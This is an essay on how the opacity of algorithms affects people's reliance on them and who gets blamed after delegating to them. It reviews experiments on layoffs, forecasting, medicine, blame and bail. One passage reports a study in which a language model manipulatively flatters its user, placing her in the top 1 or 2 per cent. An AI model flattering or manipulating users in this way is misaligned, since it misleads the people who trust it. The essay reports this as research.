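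Altintas and colleagues suggest that participants who saw the calculation thought they could do better themselves. DeStefano and colleagues heard something similar from the allocators. Most participants in the Altintas study were wrong, since only 52 of the 609 earned more than the algorithm. Learning why the algorithm worked as it did made no difference on its own, perhaps because a general rationale gives people no calculation to redo.

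The last row of the table covers participants who could watch the algorithm's profits build up next to their own. They knew much more about its competence, but still couldn't see how it worked. If people relied on the algorithm because its quality was uncertain, this group should have relied on it less. They followed it slightly more than the group with only general information, though the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.44). But the algorithm's record was good, and a poor one would probably have put people off. Altintas and colleagues also recruited this group four months after the others, which makes the comparison less secure.

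People did not need a high opinion of the algorithm to follow it. Participants followed it 48 per cent of the time when demand was erratic, compared with 38 per cent when demand was steady. Yet the erratic group's trust in it ended at 3.8 on a seven-point scale, one point lower than the steady group's. Erratic demand probably made all orders look bad, including the participants' own, so they may have relied on the algorithm because they had lost confidence in themselves.

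### Predicting apartment prices

Opacity did not raise reliance in a larger series of experiments with 3,800 participants. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2021) asked people to predict the selling prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model used either two facts about each apartment (its floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight. Some participants could see how much each fact added to the price, while for others the model was a black box. Every version predicted the same price for the apartments used in these comparisons, so only the presentation differed.

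Participants first practised on ten apartments and saw the actual price after each one, so they knew roughly how good the model was, whether or not they could see inside it. Later, for each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then predicted the price themselves.

| Version of the model | Average error in guessing its prediction | Average distance of own prediction from the model's | Average own prediction for an unusual apartment |
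|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, two facts | $132,000 | $155,000 | $1.48 million |
| Clear, eight facts | $261,000 | $164,000 | $1.38 million |
| Black box, two facts | $206,000 | $144,000 | $1.36 million |
| Black box, eight facts | $239,000 | $151,000 | $1.25 million |

People understood the clear model with two facts best, judging by how well they guessed its predictions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had expected them to follow it more closely too, but for ordinary apartments their estimates were about as far from the model's predictions as those of people using the eight-fact black box (p = 0.5). They reported more confidence in the clear model, however, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Stated confidence in a model may therefore be a poor guide to how closely people follow it.

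The last column concerns an apartment that the researchers made up, with three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model added a large sum for each bathroom, so it priced this apartment far too high. Participants with a clear model followed this bad advice more closely, predicting about $1.43 million on average, compared with $1.30 million among those with a black box. They did so even though they could see the sum added for each bathroom, which should have made the mistake easier to spot.

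The second experiment, which used lower prices, gave the same result. In the third, participants made their own prediction before seeing the model's, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, it disappeared for participants who saw a message pointing out that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect the displayed figures distracted people from the apartment itself. The manager from the layoff example could make a similar mistake with the points rule. While adding up years of service and good appraisals, she might overlook that one employee had spent most of last year on sick leave.

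These results seem to contradict those from Tapestry and the bread shop, where people followed clear models less. One likely reason is that allocators knew their products and shops, so they had their own theories to weigh against a surprising recommendation. Most people who predict apartment prices for an online study have no such theories. The bread-shop participants had no special expertise either, but they had just written down their own order, and following the algorithm meant abandoning it. People seem more inclined to correct a clear system when they have their own answer to defend, while for others the added detail may just be more to read.

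### What people think they understand

The preceding experiments varied whether people could see a system's workings, but users also differ in how much they believe they understand. In medicine, not understanding a system seems to put people off using it. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge summarise their 2021 research in Harvard Business Review's *For Patients to Trust Medical AI, They Need to Understand It*. They report that people are reluctant to rely on medical AI because they see its decisions as coming from a black box, and that people wrongly believe they understand how human doctors decide.

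Patients object to opacity in a machine but barely notice it in a doctor, which makes AI less attractive to them. But they are choosing for themselves, and they usually want the best treatment more than they want to avoid making the choice. The manager choosing whom to lay off is deciding for other people, and she might welcome opacity in a layoff system even if she would dislike it in a diagnosis.

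Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2023) report a similar pattern in *Perceived Opacity Increases Workplace Algorithm Aversion*. Their four experiments about workplaces compared attitudes towards human and algorithmic decision-makers. The results of such studies depend on whose attitudes they measure. An employee who may lose his job has good reason to dislike a decision he can't follow, but the manager may have quite different reasons for letting a system make it.

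Knowledge about AI in general seems to have the opposite effect. Harvard Business Review's *Why Understanding AI Doesn't Necessarily Lead People to Embrace It* summarizes a 2025 *Journal of Marketing* paper by Tully, Longoni and Appel as finding that people who know more about how AI works are less likely to embrace it. Tully and colleagues attribute this to a sense of magic that AI loses once people know how it works. The explanation resembles Hüholt and Szech's remark that delegators turn the AI into a "magic wizard". However, a sense of magic doesn't require a motive, so someone with no unpleasant decision to escape may be just as impressed.

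*The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) gives examples of such deference. The researchers showed participants scenarios in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, behaved manipulatively. In one scenario, the model heavily praised its user. A participant who rated her own knowledge of AI at 1 out of 5 said she would "immediately assume that the AI is right" in placing her among the top 1 or 2 per cent of people. Only a few participants responded like this, but they seem to have been sincere.

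The findings on medical AI and on general knowledge of AI are compatible. A patient who wonders how a machine reached her diagnosis is thinking about one decision and the doctor who might have made it instead. Someone who knows little about AI may never think to ask how it works. If so, opacity puts people off mainly when they notice it. People who know more about AI are also more aware of its mistakes, so their wariness may come more from those mistakes than from how AI works.

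Research on algorithm aversion suggests another reason why it matters whether users can check a system. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people were especially reluctant to use an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. To guard against this, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues put the unusual apartments last, so that a glaring error would not affect how people used the model for the other apartments.

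A system whose competence nobody can check has an advantage here, because its users never see it fail. No result can show that the manager's layoff software chose badly, so she may keep using it for years. She would then rely on it more than on a better system whose occasional failures she could see, even if she had no wish to avoid responsibility.

People who haven't seen an algorithm make mistakes often prefer its advice to a person's. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which people generally gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The tasks included estimating something from a picture and forecasting the popularity of songs. Logg and her colleagues stress that participants did this although they couldn't see the algorithm's process. Opacity didn't prevent reliance, but the experiments don't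 show whether it encouraged reliance, because no participants saw a clear version of the algorithm.

### The cost of checking

People may follow advice because checking it takes too much effort. Suppose the manager thinks there is a probability *p* that one of the system's three names rests on a mistake she could find. Missing the mistake would leave her worse off by *L*, and the effort of looking for it would leave her worse off by *c*. If she cares only about these losses, she checks when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*.

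In an invented example, a manager must sign a list of employees chosen by software. She thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a mistake, and an appeal would take 300 minutes of her time, so checking is worth 30 minutes to her. Reading the files would take 60, so she signs without reading them. If the software also gives 14 unexplained absences in March as its reason for choosing one employee, she can compare this with the attendance records in 10 minutes, so she does.

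Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had people solve mazes with a simulated AI and found that explanations reduced overreliance when they made the AI's answer easier to check. Fok and Weld likewise argue that an explanation helps people decide well only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. A route drawn through a maze lets people do this because they can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. But if an AI's explanation is that an employee scored low on "team contribution", a manager would have to find out where the score came from to verify the answer.

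An explanation can also make people less suspicious, which lowers *p*. Suppose the software writes a fluent page about each employee, with no facts the manager can look up, and her estimate of the risk falls from 10 per cent to 2. She would now spend at most 6 minutes on checking, so she won't check even if somebody puts the attendance records on her desk and cuts the time needed to 10 minutes.

Steyvers and colleagues found in 2025 that people were more confident in a language model's answers when the explanations were longer, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. Such an explanation makes the system look more transparent without making it easier to verify. Opacity will therefore tend to raise overreliance when the clear alternative gives users facts they can check, but a system that gives no explanation may leave people more alert than one that offers only reassuring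 prose.

People may avoid checking for reasons other than the effort. Some of Chan's loan officers skipped free explanations, apparently because they might learn of a bias and have to act on it. For the manager, *c* may therefore include discomfort as well as reading time. Much of the harm from a mistake would fall on the person wrongly dismissed, and *L* includes that harm only to the extent that she cares about him or expects trouble from him. A low *L* could mean that she is callous or well insulated from complaints, so it doesn't show that she uses the system to feel less responsible.

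### Following language models without checking

Recent experiments with language models suggest that people often accept answers they could check quite easily. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. In the original test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult an AI chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly.

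Participants consulted the chatbot on more than half of the questions. In the first study, their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without AI when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using it also made them more confident, even after it had misled them. Combining rewards for correct answers with feedback improved performance, but faulty advice still lowered accuracy.

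Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting the AI's answer as one's own with hardly any scrutiny. It differs from using a calculator, where a person hands over one task on purpose and still oversees the reasoning. Surrender was more common among people who trusted AI more, those who enjoy thinking less, and those with lower fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems).

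The experiments give little reason to equate surrendering judgment with handing over responsibility. A participant who gets the price of a ball wrong harms nobody, so she has hardly any responsibility to hand over. Shaw and Nave varied the chatbot's accuracy, not its opacity. A wrong answer to a question like the one about the ball takes seconds to check, since a 10-cent ball and a $1.10 bat cost $1.20 together. People can therefore accept a machine's answer uncritically even when it is easy to verify.

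Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, used questions that were much harder to check. Over five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They picked details that rarely appear in online text, and picked a language model that almost always got them wrong. Participants could always answer "I don't know". In Study 3, some participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost for "I don't know".

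| Third study | "I don't know" | Correct | Requests for AI advice, out of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 32% | 28% | not applicable |
| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% | not applicable |
| AI available, no money at stake | 2% | 11% | 5.27 |
| AI available, money at stake | 8% | 16% | 4.53 |

With AI available, people almost stopped admitting they didn't know, and they were right much less often. On these figures, participants who could use AI and had money at stake lost about 6 cents per question on average, although they could have kept their money by declining to answer. In the second study, access to AI raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9 without money at stake, and from 37.7 to 73.5 with it.

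These numbers don't measure how often language models mislead people in practice, because the researchers chose the questions and the model to produce errors. The three more recent models they tried often answered correctly, but all three failed on the hardest question.

A wish to avoid responsibility explains these results poorly. Anyone worried about being wrong could say "I don't know", which commits them to nothing, but people with AI chose this far less often than people without it. In the final study, the AI's answer appeared automatically, and "I don't know" still fell from 35 to 1 per cent without stakes and from 39 to 7 per cent with them. The effect therefore doesn't depend on people choosing to ask the AI, and most of them probably just believed it.

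Putting money at stake also made people ask for advice less often, but in Hüholt and Szech's experiment, real consequences slightly increased delegation to the AI. The difference may lie in who bears the consequences. Participants who lose 10 cents for a wrong answer want to be right, and passing the question to a machine doesn't spare them the loss. When the money goes to a charity, participants lose nothing either way, and delegating lets them avoid making the choice themselves. The comparison is only suggestive, because one study measured requests for advice on factual questions and the other measured delegation of a moral choice.

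### Making people answer for their decisions

Unlike most research on reliance, a 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick varied responsibility directly. It concerned automation bias, the tendency to let an automated aid replace one's own attention. People with such an aid make two kinds of error. They miss a problem because the aid didn't point it out, or they follow its instructions even though more reliable information contradicts them. The researchers found that people made fewer of these errors when held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

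Accountability made people more careful. If it simply made them want to use a machine to avoid blame, they should have depended on the aid more. In the manager's case, accountability raises *L*. If choosing the wrong name would mean 3,000 minutes before a tribunal instead of 300, a 10 per cent risk would justify five hours of checking, and she would read the files.

Accountability could work differently when people can pass it on. The participants in Skitka and colleagues' study had to answer for how well they did, and blaming the aid would not have improved their results. But a manager who lays people off may have superiors who accept "the system chose them" as an explanation. The more trouble she expects over the layoffs, the more useful that explanation is to her, and the less she may want to know how the system chose. The study's result supports holding people accountable for the quality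 of a decision, but it doesn't show what happens when an organisation checks only whether they used the approved tool.

*Think Before You Accept* (2026) considers making students slightly more accountable for their use of language models by asking them to justify in writing why they accept an AI's suggestions for their essays. It cites a study of 156 students in Pakistan, 35 per cent of whom reported accepting such suggestions without evaluating them critically. Writing a reason makes a student stop and think, but if the system is opaque, the only reason she can give may be that the AI recommended the change.

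### When opacity raises reliance and when it lowers it

Opacity is most likely to raise reliance among people who would otherwise correct the system. Allocators and bread-shop managers had their own views about demand, and seeing the calculation let them adjust it to fit those views. Opacity is also more likely to raise reliance when something other than the workings, such as trusted colleagues or a good record, suggests that the system is sound. It is more likely to lower reliance when people notice it and compare the machine with a person they think they understand, as patients do with doctors. Opacity may make little difference to people who have seen a model perform and have no strong views of their own, as with the ordinary apartments.

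People could show all of these patterns without wanting to shed responsibility. An allocator who overrules a clear model because she thinks she knows better takes on more responsibility for the outcome. When she can't see how a model works, she has less reason to think she knows better, and may accept its advice without feeling any less responsible for the result. If she mainly wanted to avoid blame, the clear model would arguably serve her better, because she could follow the three-week average exactly and show her boss the calculation if a shop ran out of stock.

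Even if people rely less on opaque systems on average, some may still use them to hand over responsibility. Most people in a hospital or an office might avoid a system they don't understand, while a few use it because nobody can question its choices.

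## Experiments on who gets blamed after delegation

After the manager presses the button, her staff decide whom to blame. If they blame her as much as if she had picked the three names herself, delegating protects only her self-image. That may be enough for some people, as Steffel and Williams's anonymous participants suggest. But if her staff blame her less, even a manager with no illusions about the system has a reason to use it. Hüholt and Szech's finding that delegators felt less responsible doesn't show how others would judge them.

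### Delegating to a person

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, showed that people who delegated a decision were punished less for an unfair division of money than people who chose it themselves. Participants could choose a fair division, choose an unfair one, or let someone else choose, and others could then punish them. Avoiding punishment was also a strong motive for delegating, so participants must have had some idea of how others would react.

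Delegating only the announcement of a decision can backfire. In *Shifting Blame*, Garofalo and Rott had either the decision maker or a spokesperson tell recipients how the money had been divided. When there was room for shifting blame, recipients punished both people more often and more heavily if the spokesperson announced an unfair division. Garofalo and Rott attribute this to the way spokespeople delivered the message. A standard notice from a computer might not provoke the same reaction, but a manager who picks the names herself and has the software announce them could still be blamed.

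### Delegating to an algorithm

In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl tested whether an algorithm offers the same protection. At a German university, 149 people spent up to five minutes on ten visual logic puzzles. Each then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another person's bonus, which was paid if a randomly drawn answer was correct. The delegate was another participant for 76 people and an algorithm for the other 73. The researchers had programmed the algorithm to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. Before choosing, everyone saw a chart of the algorithm's or the other participants' errors.

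Participants then judged the person whose decision affected their own pay. They could add up to €4 to that person's earnings or take up to €4 away. They didn't yet know what this person had done, so they entered an amount for each of four cases, and only the amount for the case that had occurred counted.

| Whose answer counted, and the result | Average amount added when the delegate was a person | Average amount added when the delegate was an algorithm |
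|---|---|---|
| Their own, correct | €2.03 | €2.38 |
| The delegate's, correct | €2.09 | €2.70 |
| Their own, wrong | €0.73 | €0.85 |
| The delegate's, wrong | €0.83 | €1.30 |

When the answer was wrong, people who had delegated to the algorithm received 44 cents more than people who had relied on their own work (p = 0.041). Those who had delegated to a person received only 10 cents more, which could easily be chance (p = 0.559). Feier and colleagues conclude that people can avoid punishment more easily by delegating to machines. But participants on average added money in all four cases, so "punishment" is a strong word for these results. People whose algorithm failed were rewarded less than people whose algorithm succeeded.

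The evidence that delegating to a machine protects delegators better than delegating to a person is weaker than it looks. The researchers tested each group separately, and finding a significant effect in only one group doesn't show that the effects differ. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a p-value of about 0.2 for the direct comparison. Participants also gave delegators 32 cents extra when the algorithm was right, though this difference was not significant either (p = 0.106). They may have slightly approved of using the algorithm whatever the outcome, rather than excusing its failures in particular.

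Delegators did not clearly take advantage of this leniency. In the algorithm group, 56 per cent delegated, compared with 46 per cent in the other group. The sample was small, and a rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from 6 percentage points lower to 26 higher, so the study could have missed a large increase. The number of puzzles people thought they had got wrong did predict delegation.

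Everyone had seen the algorithm's error record, so any leniency toward people who delegated did not depend on its competence being hard to check. It is hard to say what effect hiding the record would have had. Feier and colleagues note that people might consider it careless to hand such a task to a machine, or might see the machine's failure as outside the delegator's control. An unknown record would strengthen both reactions. The manager's staff could accuse her of gambling with their jobs, or excuse her because she couldn't have known how often the algorithm made mistakes.

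An earlier version of *Hiding Behind Machines* describes a case in which blaming the machine failed. Lufthansa's ticket prices rose sharply after its competitor Air Berlin went bankrupt in 2017, and the airline blamed its automated booking system. The public stayed angry, and the head of Germany's cartel office replied that "companies can't hide behind algorithms". Lufthansa stood to profit from the higher prices, while the delegators in the experiment earned nothing from a wrong answer. People may be more willing to excuse someone who gained nothing from the machine's decision. If so, the manager's staff might forgive her but still blame the company, because it saves three salaries.

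### Working in a team with an AI

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite result. In four online studies, 1,801 people read about a two-person team that processed bank loans and made a harmful mistake. One member was human, and the other was either a human colleague or an AI system. Nothing in the story indicated which of them caused the mistake. Participants divided the responsibility on a slider from 0 (all on the teammate) to 100 (all on the first human). In some versions, the first human was the participant.

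| The human being judged | The team's mistake | Share with an AI teammate | Share with a human teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | Discrimination (first study) | 48 | 41 |
| The participant | Loans too large to repay | 59 | 48 |
| The participant | Discrimination (fourth study) | 56 | 45 |
| Someone else | Discrimination (fourth study) | 64 | 55 |
| Someone else | Falsified financial records | 65 | 51 |
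| Someone else | Wrong file numbers | 65 | 54 |

In every comparison, the human received a larger share of the responsibility when the teammate was an AI, even though participants judging themselves had an obvious reason to blame the machine. The seriousness of the mistake made no significant difference. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that people see an AI as bound by its instructions and role, so they see the human as the one who was free to act otherwise. In their second study, participants' ratings of each teammate's autonomy statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect. However, participants gave these ratings after assigning responsibility, so some may have chosen ratings to fit the judgment they had just made.

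Because of the slider, every point a participant gave the human came off the teammate's share, so the results show that people assign less responsibility to an AI than to a colleague. They don't show that working with an AI attracts more blame than working alone, because nobody in the stories worked alone. Participants still gave the AI between 35 and 52 of the 100 points. Feier and colleagues, by contrast, compared delegators with people who had used their own answers, and participants could take money only from the delegator, since an algorithm has no earnings to lose.

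The two studies differ on whether a machine or a person better protects someone from blame, although the evidence favoring the machine is weak. One possible reason is that in the puzzle experiment everyone could tell whose answer was wrong, and the delegator had no part in the error itself. In the bank, the human and the AI worked on the loans together, so participants may have assumed that the human could have stepped in. By that reasoning, the manager would get more protection from pressing a button that puts the system's list into effect than from drafting a list with its help. Also, one study involved real money, while the other asked people to imagine a situation.

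People are also kinder to themselves than to others. Dong and Bocian (2024), cited by Nyilasy and colleagues, found that people assigned AI more responsibility for their own transgressions than for other people's. Consistent with this, participants in the fourth study about the bank took 56 points themselves when they had an AI teammate but gave 64 to another person in the same position. With a human teammate, they took 45 points and gave another person 55, so the bias in that study was not specific to AI.

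Because of this bias, the manager may expect her staff to place more of the responsibility on the software than they actually would.

### Warnings and restricted choices

An AI can also affect blame when it only gives a warning. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, asked 746 people to read about a driver at a junction with poor visibility as another car with right of way approached. The driver's car had an AI assistant, switched either on or off, that gave warnings by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. Participants rated the driver's and the assistant's responsibility on separate scales from −100 to 100.

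When there was a crash, participants rated the driver 28 points less responsible and the assistant 47 points more responsible if the assistant was on. They still rated the driver 68 points more responsible than the assistant. Participants held the assistant partly responsible even though they agreed that it was a tool. A human-sounding voice can't explain this, because it made no difference whether the assistant spoke or vibrated.

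In a follow-up with 194 people, the warning system did not use AI, and the driver crashed in every version. Participants did not hold this system more responsible when it was on. Longin and colleagues conclude that people share responsibility between a driver and a warning system only if the system uses AI. This conclusion is convincing for the system's share but less so for the driver's. Participants rated drivers 17 points less responsible when the ordinary system was on. This drop was not significant in the main statistical test (p = 0.156), yet its published confidence interval excludes zero. The difference between this drop and the 28-point drop with the AI system could easily be chance, so much of the reduction in the driver's responsibility may come from having any warning system.

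Participants gave the assistant far more credit than blame. They rated an active assistant 86 points more responsible when the driver avoided a crash than when the driver crashed. Among drivers who avoided a crash, they rated those with an active assistant 43 points less responsible than those whose assistant was off. Someone who relies on an AI may therefore lose credit when things go well. The delegators in the puzzle experiment lost none, perhaps because participants were rewarding their choice of delegate. If the manager's staff reacted as Longin's participants did, they would praise the software more than the manager for a list that turned out well.

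How responsible a person feels also depends on whether she has any real choice. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Six possible actions appeared each time, but for some participants an AI had greyed out all but four, two or one of them as unsafe. In the last emergency every action led to a crash, so everyone experienced at least one failure.

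Participants left with one option felt less responsible than the others. They also felt they had contributed less to the crash and known less about the situation. Those with two options felt about as responsible as those with all six. Participants could also reject every option, but they did so in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions, probably because doing nothing would not have saved the drone. Being able to reject the only option did little to preserve their sense of responsibility.

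Participants with one option also made better and faster decisions, but removing only two or four of the six options did not detectably improve them. The restriction that helped the drone most also left its overseers feeling least responsible. The AI in the experiment always kept a correct action available until the final emergency, so the result doesn't show how well people would do with a system that removed good options by mistake.

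Faas and colleagues measured how responsible overseers felt, but other people may judge them differently. *Hiding Behind Machines* discusses Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a machine's failure she could not control. Suppose the company's software shows the manager one list and an "approve" button. She may feel she decided nothing, but her staff see her signature and may not know she had no alternative. The company could make her feel more responsible by adding a second, obviously worse list. Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices because these give her no real control over the outcome.

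### Blame with and without an explanation

None of these experiments varied whether anyone could follow the machine's reasoning. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) discusses why this might matter. It attributes to Robbins the argument for explainable AI that explanations let people trace responsibility back to designers, users and even the patients or others whom a decision affects. The paper accepts that using such systems responsibly requires explanations, but argues that explanations produced after a decision may conflict with how the public sees an AI's agency and blameworthiness.

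An explanation could shift blame onto a user by giving her a chance to notice a mistake. For example, the manager might be blamed more if the system's explanation showed that it chose an employee for his 14 absences in March, when he was on parental leave. But an explanation could also shift blame onto the machine, because a system that gives reasons may seem more like an agent that acts on them. An opaque system would therefore protect her if the first effect is stronger, and expose her to more blame if the second is.

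In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) tested how an AI's explanations affect blame in three experiments with 1,153 people. In the first, a company used an AI to hire software developers, and the AI rejected an applicant. Participants read that the AI gave no explanation, that it rejected her for lack of experience, or that it rejected her because she was a woman. They then rated how much blame the AI, its developer and the company using it deserved. In the other two experiments, a hospital's AI wrongly classified a patient as non-critical, and the patient either recovered with medication or died.

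Across the three experiments, an ordinary explanation did not change how much people blamed the AI, the developer or the user. With roughly 380 people in each condition overall, the experiments would probably have detected a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, so any effect on average blame is likely to be small. Lima and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people blamed a machine's users less when the machine explained its mistake. That would contradict the idea that explanations expose users to blame, but their larger set of experiments found no change.

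In Lima and colleagues' experiments, what the AI's explanation said mattered more than whether it gave one. When the AI gave a discriminatory reason, participants blamed the developer more and the user somewhat more, but they did not blame the AI more. The increase in blame for the user was clearest in the hiring experiment. In the hospital experiment it was small, and blame for the user depended mainly on whether the patient died. The finding about the AI fits research by Bigman and colleagues, cited in *Hiding Behind Machines*, in which people were less outraged by discrimination from an algorithm than from a person.

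Some participants wrote that the AI had made the judgment or was itself to blame. They blamed it about as much as they blamed the humans, but they blamed the user no less than other participants did, and the developer slightly more. Participants rated each party on a separate scale, so they could blame all three heavily, which Nyilasy and colleagues' slider did not allow. The manager's staff might likewise blame the software and be just as angry with her.

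Participants also thought users and developers had a stronger obligation than the AI to make sure the decision was correct. In the hiring experiment, they rated the company's obligation at 4.03 on a scale from 0 to 6, and the AI's at 2.66. Explanations made no significant difference, so a company shouldn't expect people to require less care from it when it can't explain its system's choice.

These experiments test only part of how opacity could affect blame. Participants received the explanation with the decision and weren't told that anyone had read it beforehand, ignored it or been unable to get one, so it didn't clearly change what the user knew. To find out whether explanations move blame onto users, researchers would need to tell some participants that the manager had seen the system's reasons before she approved the list, and others that the system could not give her any. They would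 also need to ask about an individual, because people may judge a manager differently from a company or a hospital.

The results still suggest how an opaque system might protect its user. Blame rose when an explanation revealed discrimination, but did not change when the explanation was innocent. A company that suspects its system is biased, and cares only about blame, therefore has little to gain from explanations and something to lose. This protection depends on people accepting that the reasons were unavailable, because they may punish wilful ignorance more heavily, as Chan's participants did.

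## Evidence from workplaces, usage records and court cases

In the experiments on delegation and blame, most participants encountered an AI system once and had little to lose. Doctors, judges and programmers use such systems routinely and may have to answer for the results, so their situation is more like the manager's. But apart from the field experiment at Tapestry, researchers have mostly had to observe how people use the systems they already have, which makes it harder to tell why someone follows a system or ignores it.

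### Radiologists and unexplained diagnoses

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied 40 radiologists at a large teaching hospital in an American city. Over ten months, they observed the radiologists for more than 500 hours, took notes on over 1,000 cases, and conducted 33 interviews. Three departments each used a different AI tool, for lung cancer, breast cancer and "bone age" (how far a child's skeleton has developed).

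The three tools were about equally opaque. All used neural networks and had good published performance, but none gave reasons for its results. The lung tool, for example, drew a circle on the scan, and the bone-age tool entered a figure in the report. Radiologists had to form their own opinion before looking at the tool's result, so they could rely on the tool but could not hand the judgment over to it. In all three departments, the radiologist's opinion differed from the tool's result more often than it matched.

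| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' own uncertainty | High | High | Lower |
| What they could check the AI's result against | Detailed CT scans in many thin slices | Breast x-rays, sometimes ultrasound | One x-ray of the hand and a book of standard images |
| What they usually did when it disagreed | Examined its result closely and often changed their diagnosis | Glanced at its result and dismissed it | Looked at the same images again and kept their opinion |

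The lung radiologists zoomed in on each spot the AI had marked, adjusted the contrast, and compared it with older scans. The AI had marked three possible nodules (small growths) that one radiologist had not marked. After examining them, he rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. The breast radiologists each saw over 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on a case, and several said the AI's results weren't worth the time it took to look into them.

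The bone-age radiologists were puzzled that the AI gave ages such as 11 years and 8 months, because they worked in whole years. One said she would have no answer if someone asked her how she knew it was 11 years and 8 months. The theoretical argument about accountability predicts this reaction, because an opaque result is unattractive to someone who expects to have to explain it.

Opacity can't explain the differences between the departments, because it was similar in all three. The radiologists relied most on the tool whose individual results they were able and willing to check. The bolder reading of Hüholt and Szech's suggestion, that people are drawn to a system because they can't find out how good it is, would predict the opposite. But three departments are a small sample, and they differed in other ways. Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that time pressure mattered, as did whether the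 tool made radiologists less uncertain. The lung radiologists also thought their tool found things they missed, which is a good reason to use it.

A radiologist in the lung department said she knew of nobody who looked less closely at a case because of AI, since "at the end of the day, you're still responsible". A breast radiologist said she couldn't skip a biopsy of something she found worrying just because the AI had rated it normal. Radiologists may have wanted to sound conscientious in front of researchers and trainees, but their behaviour broadly matched what they said.

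Lebovitz and colleagues write that radiologists who didn't examine the AI's results either ignored them or accepted them without much thought. But in nearly all the cases they describe in detail, the radiologists ignored the results, so the study provides little evidence about how often doctors accept opaque advice uncritically. The hospital was also well funded and held its staff to high standards. Lebovitz and colleagues expect less careful use in hospitals with fewer resources, where a doctor may have more reason to let the machine decide, if only to save time.

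The bone-age algorithm was opaque partly because the hospital hadn't installed a feature that mapped which parts of the x-ray had influenced its result. Two radiologists spent part of an afternoon guessing whether the AI used the wrist bones. Unlike the loan officers who skipped Chan's explanations, they wanted to know, perhaps because finding out didn't put a bonus at risk.

### Bail judges and official recommendations

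In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant must post money to leave jail before trial. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) examines what happened in Kentucky when the state began recommending how judges should act on a risk rating they already had.

The rating came from a checklist of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the defendant had previously failed to appear in court. Each answer could add points, up to a total of 24. A court officer told the judge over the phone whether the risk was low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more). In June 2011, a law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without asking for money, which Albright calls lenient bail. The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and didn't change how officers calculated the points. A judge could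 override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

Albright argues that a recommendation can change a judge's decision without telling her anything new about the defendant, because it reduces the consequences she faces if a lenient decision goes wrong. In Albright's model, judges compare the expected downsides for themselves of two choices. A judge who releases someone without money bail risks criticism if the defendant misses court or is arrested again. If she requires money bail, the defendant may be unable to pay and stay in jail, which also has a downside for her.

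An example with invented numbers illustrates this. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a defendant will cause trouble if she releases him, and she rates the harm to her from the resulting criticism at 100. The expected harm to her of releasing him is 20. If she sets money bail, there is a 50 per cent chance that he stays in jail, which she rates as a harm to her of 30, so the expected harm is 15 and she sets bail. Then the legislature recommends release. She already knew his risk level, so she still puts the chance of trouble at 20 per cent. But if it happens, she can now say that she followed the state's recommendation, which reduces the harm from criticism to 70. The expected harm of releasing him falls to 14, so she releases him.

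Judges could already hear the risk level before the new law, so the law should have changed little if recommendations mattered only for the information they gave about risk. Albright tested this on about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013, with high-risk cases, which received no recommendation, as the comparison group.

| Cases | Baseline rate of lenient bail | Estimated increase | Relative increase |
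|---|---|---|---|
| All low- and moderate-risk cases | 31% | 15 percentage points | about 50% |
| Cases near the cut-off for high risk | 16% | 4.6 to 6.2 points | 30 to 40% |
| Minor charges with no risk factors | 66% | 14 to 15 points | about 22% |

The first estimate is probably too high. Before the law, judges could choose whether to hear the risk level, and Albright estimates that they used it in about 80 per cent of cases. Some of the increase may therefore come from judges who were hearing the level for the first time. The range in the second row allows for this. The third row avoids most of the problem because a judge doesn't need a checklist to see that someone with no criminal record and a minor charge is low-risk. Judges still became more lenient in these cases after the law recommended leniency.

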